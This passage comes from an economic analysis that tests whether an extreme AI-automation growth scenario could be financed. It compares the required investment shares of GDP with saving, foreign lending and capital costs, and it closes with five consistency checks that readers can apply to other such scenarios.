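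6. GDP averages $113.50, the midpoint of its starting and final values, so investment averages 73% of GDP.

Most of the growth comes late, so GDP is below that midpoint for much of the period, which brings the figure closer to 75%. Without AI, investment would be 24% of GDP. In 2025 prices, $83 corresponds to about $28 trillion a year.

Investment would have to be even higher in the final year. The paper puts GDP growth in that year at 15.4% and TFP growth at 7.3%. Because employment is falling, capital growth has to supply most of the difference. Even if employment stayed constant, capital would have to grow by about 15% that year, which would require investing at least 80% of GDP.

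Other spending cannot shrink enough to make room. Workers' consumption averages about 46% of GDP over the period. Without AI, consumption and investment together leave 14% of GDP for government purchases and everything else. If that share stays the same, then

46% + 14% + 73% = 133%

even if owners consume nothing at all. If they spend 20% of their income, the total is 143%. During the build-up, the economy is therefore short of saving, and every dollar that the rich spend on themselves makes the shortage worse.

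Such a shortage would raise interest rates and the prices of chips and construction, and cause a surge in imports, rather than leave goods unsold. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes the same sequence in a formal model. An investment boom pushes up the real interest rate, and owners of capital postpone consumption to pay for the new machines. Their saving brings the rate down only later. In this model, the rich help sustain the boom by consuming less, which is the opposite of the plutonomy argument.

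The boom in Caballero's model also depends on optimistic share prices. If prices fall before enough capital is in place, the economy returns to where it began. If they fall later, shareholders lose money but the capital remains. A scenario with a crash therefore has to specify how much capital investors have built by then.

### What could close the gap

The paper assumes that capital can grow so fast mainly because foreigners would finance it. They would have to cover spending equal to 43% of American GDP, or about $16 trillion a year at 2025 prices. Other countries would also need enough spare capacity to make the imported equipment, and it is doubtful that they would have it if they were building their own data centres.

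Foreign money makes the build-up easier but makes it harder for rich Americans to sustain demand afterwards, because foreign lenders would also expect a return. After three and a half years, they would own about $171 of the $544 of capital. At the scenario's net return of 8.3%, they would receive $14 a year, leaving American owners with about $58 instead of $72.60. To keep consumption at 62% of GDP, those owners would have to spend 48% of their income instead of 39%.

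Cheaper machines would reduce the investment required. The paper has a single kind of capital, so it does not distinguish computers from buildings. If the extra capital cost half as much as the paper assumes, investment would average about half of GDP. But when chip prices are falling quickly, chips also lose resale value quickly, so their owners have to charge more for their use. If the extra capital were mostly chips and lost 20% of its value each year instead of 5%, investment at the original prices would have to average about 86% of GDP.

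A slower build-up would help too. If the economy reached the same position relative to the no-AI path in 2035, investment would average 46% of GDP. Alternatively, less capital could be built by 2030. The paper's results for other capital supply elasticities show how much this would help:

| Scenario and capital supply elasticity | Capital, 2030 | GDP, 2030 | Average investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
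| No AI | $348 | $100 | 24% |
| Substantial, 3 | $396 | $108 | 37% |
| Extreme, 1 | $464 | $121 | 54% |
| Extreme, 3 | $544 | $132 | 73% |
| Extreme, unlimited | $634 | $143 | 93% |

The versions of the extreme scenario that are best for workers are the hardest to finance. Unlimited capital at the old price gives the largest wage gain, but investors have to spend almost all of GDP. With an elasticity of 1, the average wage falls below the no-AI path, and investment still takes more than twice its normal share of GDP. The substantial scenario also needs an exceptional investment boom, but foreign lenders and a moderate rise in saving could more plausibly fund it.

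If Americans had to finance the extreme scenario themselves without changing their saving habits, consumption would average about 57% of GDP and other purchases 14%, leaving 29% for investment. That would pay for a capital stock about 7% above the no-AI path by 2030, or perhaps 10% if saving rose as income shifted to owners.

The paper's formulas for an economy at full employment imply that, with 10% more capital, the rental price of capital would be about 65% higher and the average wage about 36% lower. In the model, a firm gives automated work back to people if capital becomes so expensive relative to labour that AI no longer saves money. Here the relative price of capital would rise by 0.94 in logarithms, which is more than AI's gain of 0.80 on each instance, so firms would automate less than the scenario assumes and wages would fall by less than 36%. The scenario therefore cannot happen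 as described without a great deal of foreign money or extra saving.

Households might save more if the return were high enough. A common assumption is that savers require one extra percentage point of return for each extra point of growth in consumption per person. If that growth rose from 1.7% to 5% a year, the required return would rise from 6.5% to 9.8%, above the 8.3% that capital earns in the scenario. This link is planned for a later version of the paper.

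Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development and the economy. In it, an imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximise the value of households' consumption over time. Adding capital quickly costs extra, which gives the planner a reason to spread out investment. *GATE* is better suited than the Anthropic Institute's model to checking whether a build-up is affordable. But it has only one representative household, so it cannot show how spending is split between rich and poor. It also assumes that displaced workers either move smoothly into other work or leave the labour force for good.

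### When the build-up ends

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of machines and AI covers the investment needed to continue automating. Before that point, automation also relies on workers' savings, so cutting wages removes some of its funding.

In the extreme scenario, lost wages barely reduce the money available for investment. Total pay hardly changes, so workers still save about $6 a year. The part of owners' income that they do not consume rises from $32 to $58. But continuing at the final year's pace would take more than $100 of investment, so the economy has not reached breakaway by 2030, even before owners pay any taxes.

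If automation slowed down after 2030, the answer would change. Replacing worn-out capital and expanding it by 2% a year would take only 7% of $544, or $38. Owners could pay for that easily, and the shortage of saving would turn into a surplus. With MPCs of 0.9 and 0.2, total spending would be

$68.50 consumption + $38 investment + $18.50 other purchases = $125

which is about $7 less than the economy could produce. Owners would have to spend 30% of their income to buy the rest. The scenario therefore needs the rich to save heavily until the machines are built and then to spend more freely.

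Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output, because it moves income to people who save more of it. The ability to finance more automation therefore does not prove that the economy is growing, or that anyone will want what the new machines make.

### An early test

The extreme scenario would show up in investment sooner than in GDP or unemployment. The paper's formulas put capital about 4% above the no-AI path at the start of 2027 and 13% above it a year later. Building that much in a single year would take about half of GDP, twice the normal share for investment. Furman puts the extra spending on data centres so far at 1.3% of GDP.

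Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. If total American investment is still close to a quarter of GDP at the end of 2027, the extreme scenario is not happening on the paper's schedule, however capable AI has become. A large rise would be weaker evidence for the scenario, since investors could be building for demand that never appears.

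### Five checks for any scenario

A reader can apply the same checks to other scenarios, including those that give only a few numbers:

1. Wages and capital income must add up to GDP. A scenario fails this check if pay and profits both grow faster than output, or if it gives a labour share that does not match its wages and employment.
2. Consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports must also add up to GDP. If planned spending comes to less than the economy can produce, the scenario should include unsold goods and layoffs. If it comes to more, there should be rising interest rates, inflation or a flood of imports. A steady boom with neither is a sign that the writer has not counted.
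3. Investors must be able to build the capital in time. To check this, divide the increase in capital by the number of years, add replacement and compare the total with GDP. The warning sign is an investment share far above normal while consumption also booms and nobody abroad is lending.
4. Service prices must match the movement of workers. The warning sign is a large pay rise in jobs that unemployed office workers could enter quickly, such as cleaning and kitchen work in the extreme scenario.
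5. The same top earners cannot both lose their jobs and spend freely. A scenario fails if it relies on the spending of today's top tenth while AI cuts their salaries. It needs a separate group that lives mainly on capital and is rich enough to make up for what the professionals stop spending.
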